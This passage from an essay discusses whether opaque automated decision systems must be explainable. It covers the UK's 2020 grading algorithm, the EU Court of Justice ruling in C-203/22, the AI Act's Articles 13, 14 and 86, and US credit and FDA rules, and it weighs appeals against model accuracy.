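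Pamuk's alternative is a system-level justification, in which officials explain what they designed the whole system to achieve, which mistakes they were more willing to accept, and who gains and loses. The British government ended up giving one in 2020, after it cancelled school-leaving exams because of the pandemic and assigned grades by algorithm. The algorithm used each school's past results and teachers' rankings of their students. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The government explained that it had wanted to prevent grade inflation. People could then connect that aim to the pattern of losses, and their protests led to the resignations of the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant, even though, according to Pamuk, the algorithm was legal.

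Officials could justify an opaque system in this way, because they can defend their aims and measure the system's effects on different groups without looking inside the model. But the British algorithm did not use machine learning, and its readable rules probably made the cause of the losses easier to find. Justifying the whole system also would not show whether a particular student's grade was a mistake, so she would still need a way to appeal.

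### What European law requires

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". It also lets them ask for human intervention and contest the result. The EU Court of Justice clarified what this information must include in its February 2025 ruling in case C-203/22. The case concerned an Austrian mobile-phone company that had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet.

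The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed with different data, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

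Under this ruling, the customer has to be able to understand the explanation, and a good test record cannot replace it. The ruling does not require a readable model, but it does legally require the explanation to describe the calculation accurately. A clear explanation that misdescribed the calculation would not satisfy the words "actually applied".

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it calls high-risk. The European Commission proposed postponing these in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the new dates in July 2026:

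| Article | Who must understand | What they must understand | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The organisation using the system | The output, well enough to interpret it and use it appropriately | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| 14 | The people who oversee the system | Its abilities and limits, its output, and when to override or stop it | The same dates |
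| 86 | The person affected by a decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, with uncertain effect before December 2027 |

*Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, gives credit scoring and recruitment as examples of the listed uses, and medical devices as an example of the regulated products. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, but testing for this does not replace the requirements of Articles 13 and 14. Preset limits do not replace them either, although the oversight that Article 14 requires includes the power to stop a system.

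The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*) covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system. It can therefore apply when a loan officer makes the final decision, whereas the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions may not. But it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and an article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this may leave it with little practical effect. The Act's entry on credit scoring also excludes fraud detection, so a customer whose payment was blocked by Stripe's Radar could not rely on that entry. A sepsis alert would probably count as a medical device instead of a listed use. Articles 13 and 14 would then entitle the hospital and its staff to understand the alert, but the patient would have no right to an explanation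 under Article 86.

It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable, in which the general date is 2 August 2026 and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until then. The new duties also exempt systems already on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly, which gives a private lender a reason to keep an old scoring model for as long as it can. Public authorities must make their existing systems comply by August 2030.

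Organisations do not yet know exactly how much explanation Article 13 will require. Only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it covered quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The 2026 law also weakened organisations' duty to train staff, from ensuring that staff know enough about AI to taking measures to support that knowledge.

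### Credit and clinical software in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons for a refusal. A lender cannot offer its model's accuracy in place of reasons, or say only that the applicant's score was too low. If it used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system scored. But the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In the loan example, the bank could list "income" and "debts" without giving the counterfactual that €3,000 more income would have been enough.

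Bank supervisors have a different purpose, to keep banks sound. In guidance from 2011, the Federal Reserve and another American regulator asked banks to have their models challenged by informed people who had not built them. In a 2025 paper from the Financial Stability Institute, which advises supervisors around the world, Fernando Pérez-Cruz and colleagues proposed letting banks use complex models that nobody can fully explain if the models perform better and the bank has adequate safeguards. When banks use such models to calculate how much capital they need, supervisors could restrict the models to certain risks or set a minimum for the result. That minimum protects depositors even if the model is wrong, but it does not help an applicant whom the bank refused by mistake.

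American medical law comes closest to treating understanding and testing as alternatives. Since 2016, software that advises clinicians has not been regulated as a medical device if it meets several conditions, one of which is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. In 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave a sepsis alarm as an example of software that it regulates as a device. The maker has to show that such a device is reasonably safe and effective for its intended use, and tests can show this even if no doctor can follow the computation.

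The FDA can also limit future changes by approving a plan for them along with the device. The maker can then update its model within that plan without applying again. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its approach to unregulated software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The exemption depends on clinicians being able to review a recommendation, but experiments suggest that they often miss its errors.

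### Whether a duty to explain leads to worse decisions

Opponents argue that explanation duties deny people better decisions. London made this complaint about preferring simple models in medicine. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains more broadly that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the recent changes "more cosmetic than real". People do get less accurate decisions wherever a law or an official rules out the most accurate model. But neither the AI Act nor the Austrian ruling requires readable models, and for the tables of data that lenders use, readable models are often nearly as accurate as the best opaque ones.

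Even where a readable model is less accurate, people may get better decisions if they can appeal. Suppose a benefits agency decides 10,000 claims. An opaque model gets 8% of them wrong and a readable model 10%, and half the mistakes in each case are wrongful refusals:

opaque: 400 wrongful refusals + 400 wrongful approvals = 800 mistakes

readable: 500 wrongful refusals + 500 wrongful approvals = 1,000 mistakes

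Suppose also that nobody can appeal successfully against the opaque model. The agency would then make fewer mistakes overall with the readable model if appeals corrected more than 200 of its 500 wrongful refusals, or 40%. It would end up with fewer wrongful refusals if appeals corrected more than 100, or 20%. Agencies could measure these rates, but they would also have to count the correct refusals that appeals overturned.

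Appeals can also reveal that a system is much less accurate than its owner believes. Between 2013 and 2015, a program in Michigan automatically accused people of unemployment fraud, and some learned of this only when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of these accusations and found that 93% were wrong. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), notes that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, likewise calls for explanations under Article 86 to be good enough for people to challenge decisions.

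Tshilidzi Marwala, who heads the United Nations University, goes further in UNU's *Rational Opacity* (2026). Marwala argues that a decision can be statistically optimal and still unjust if nobody can explain it, contest it or answer for it. He uses "rational opacity" for a condition in which processes that nobody can fully explain produce the most important decisions in public life. (Queloz (2025), in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, uses the same term more narrowly, for not knowing how a model derived an output or why anyone should accept it.)

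Marwala starts from the economist Herbert Simon's idea that limited information and mental capacity restrict human rationality. AI loosens those limits, but only for those who control it, so the people affected fall further behind in their ability to understand and challenge decisions. Marwala admits that governments have always been somewhat opaque, but people could at least question an official and appeal. He wants regulators to examine how a system makes decisions as well as its results, and to use AI to scrutinise AI. He also wants governments to settle who is responsible when a system makes a mistake.

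The essay is less convincing when it says that people cannot meaningfully appeal a decision nobody can explain. An agency could let anyone it refuses have the claim decided again by an official who has not seen the model's output and must give reasons. The agency could then keep an accurate but opaque model for the first decision, and would need only enough staff to decide the appeals, not all 10,000 claims. However, the official might be less accurate than the model, and the applicant would still not know why the model had refused the claim.

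It is hard to say what would be wrong with a loan system that never made a mistake, because a borrower either repays or does not, and a perfect predictor would refuse only people who were going to default. Accuracy alone could not settle the British grades, because the students had not sat the exams and there were no true grades for the algorithm to match. The government had to choose between preserving past averages and giving more weight to teachers' judgements. Decisions about parole and child protection also combine predictions with choices about which risks are acceptable, and officials have to defend those choices even if a more accurate model improves the predictions.
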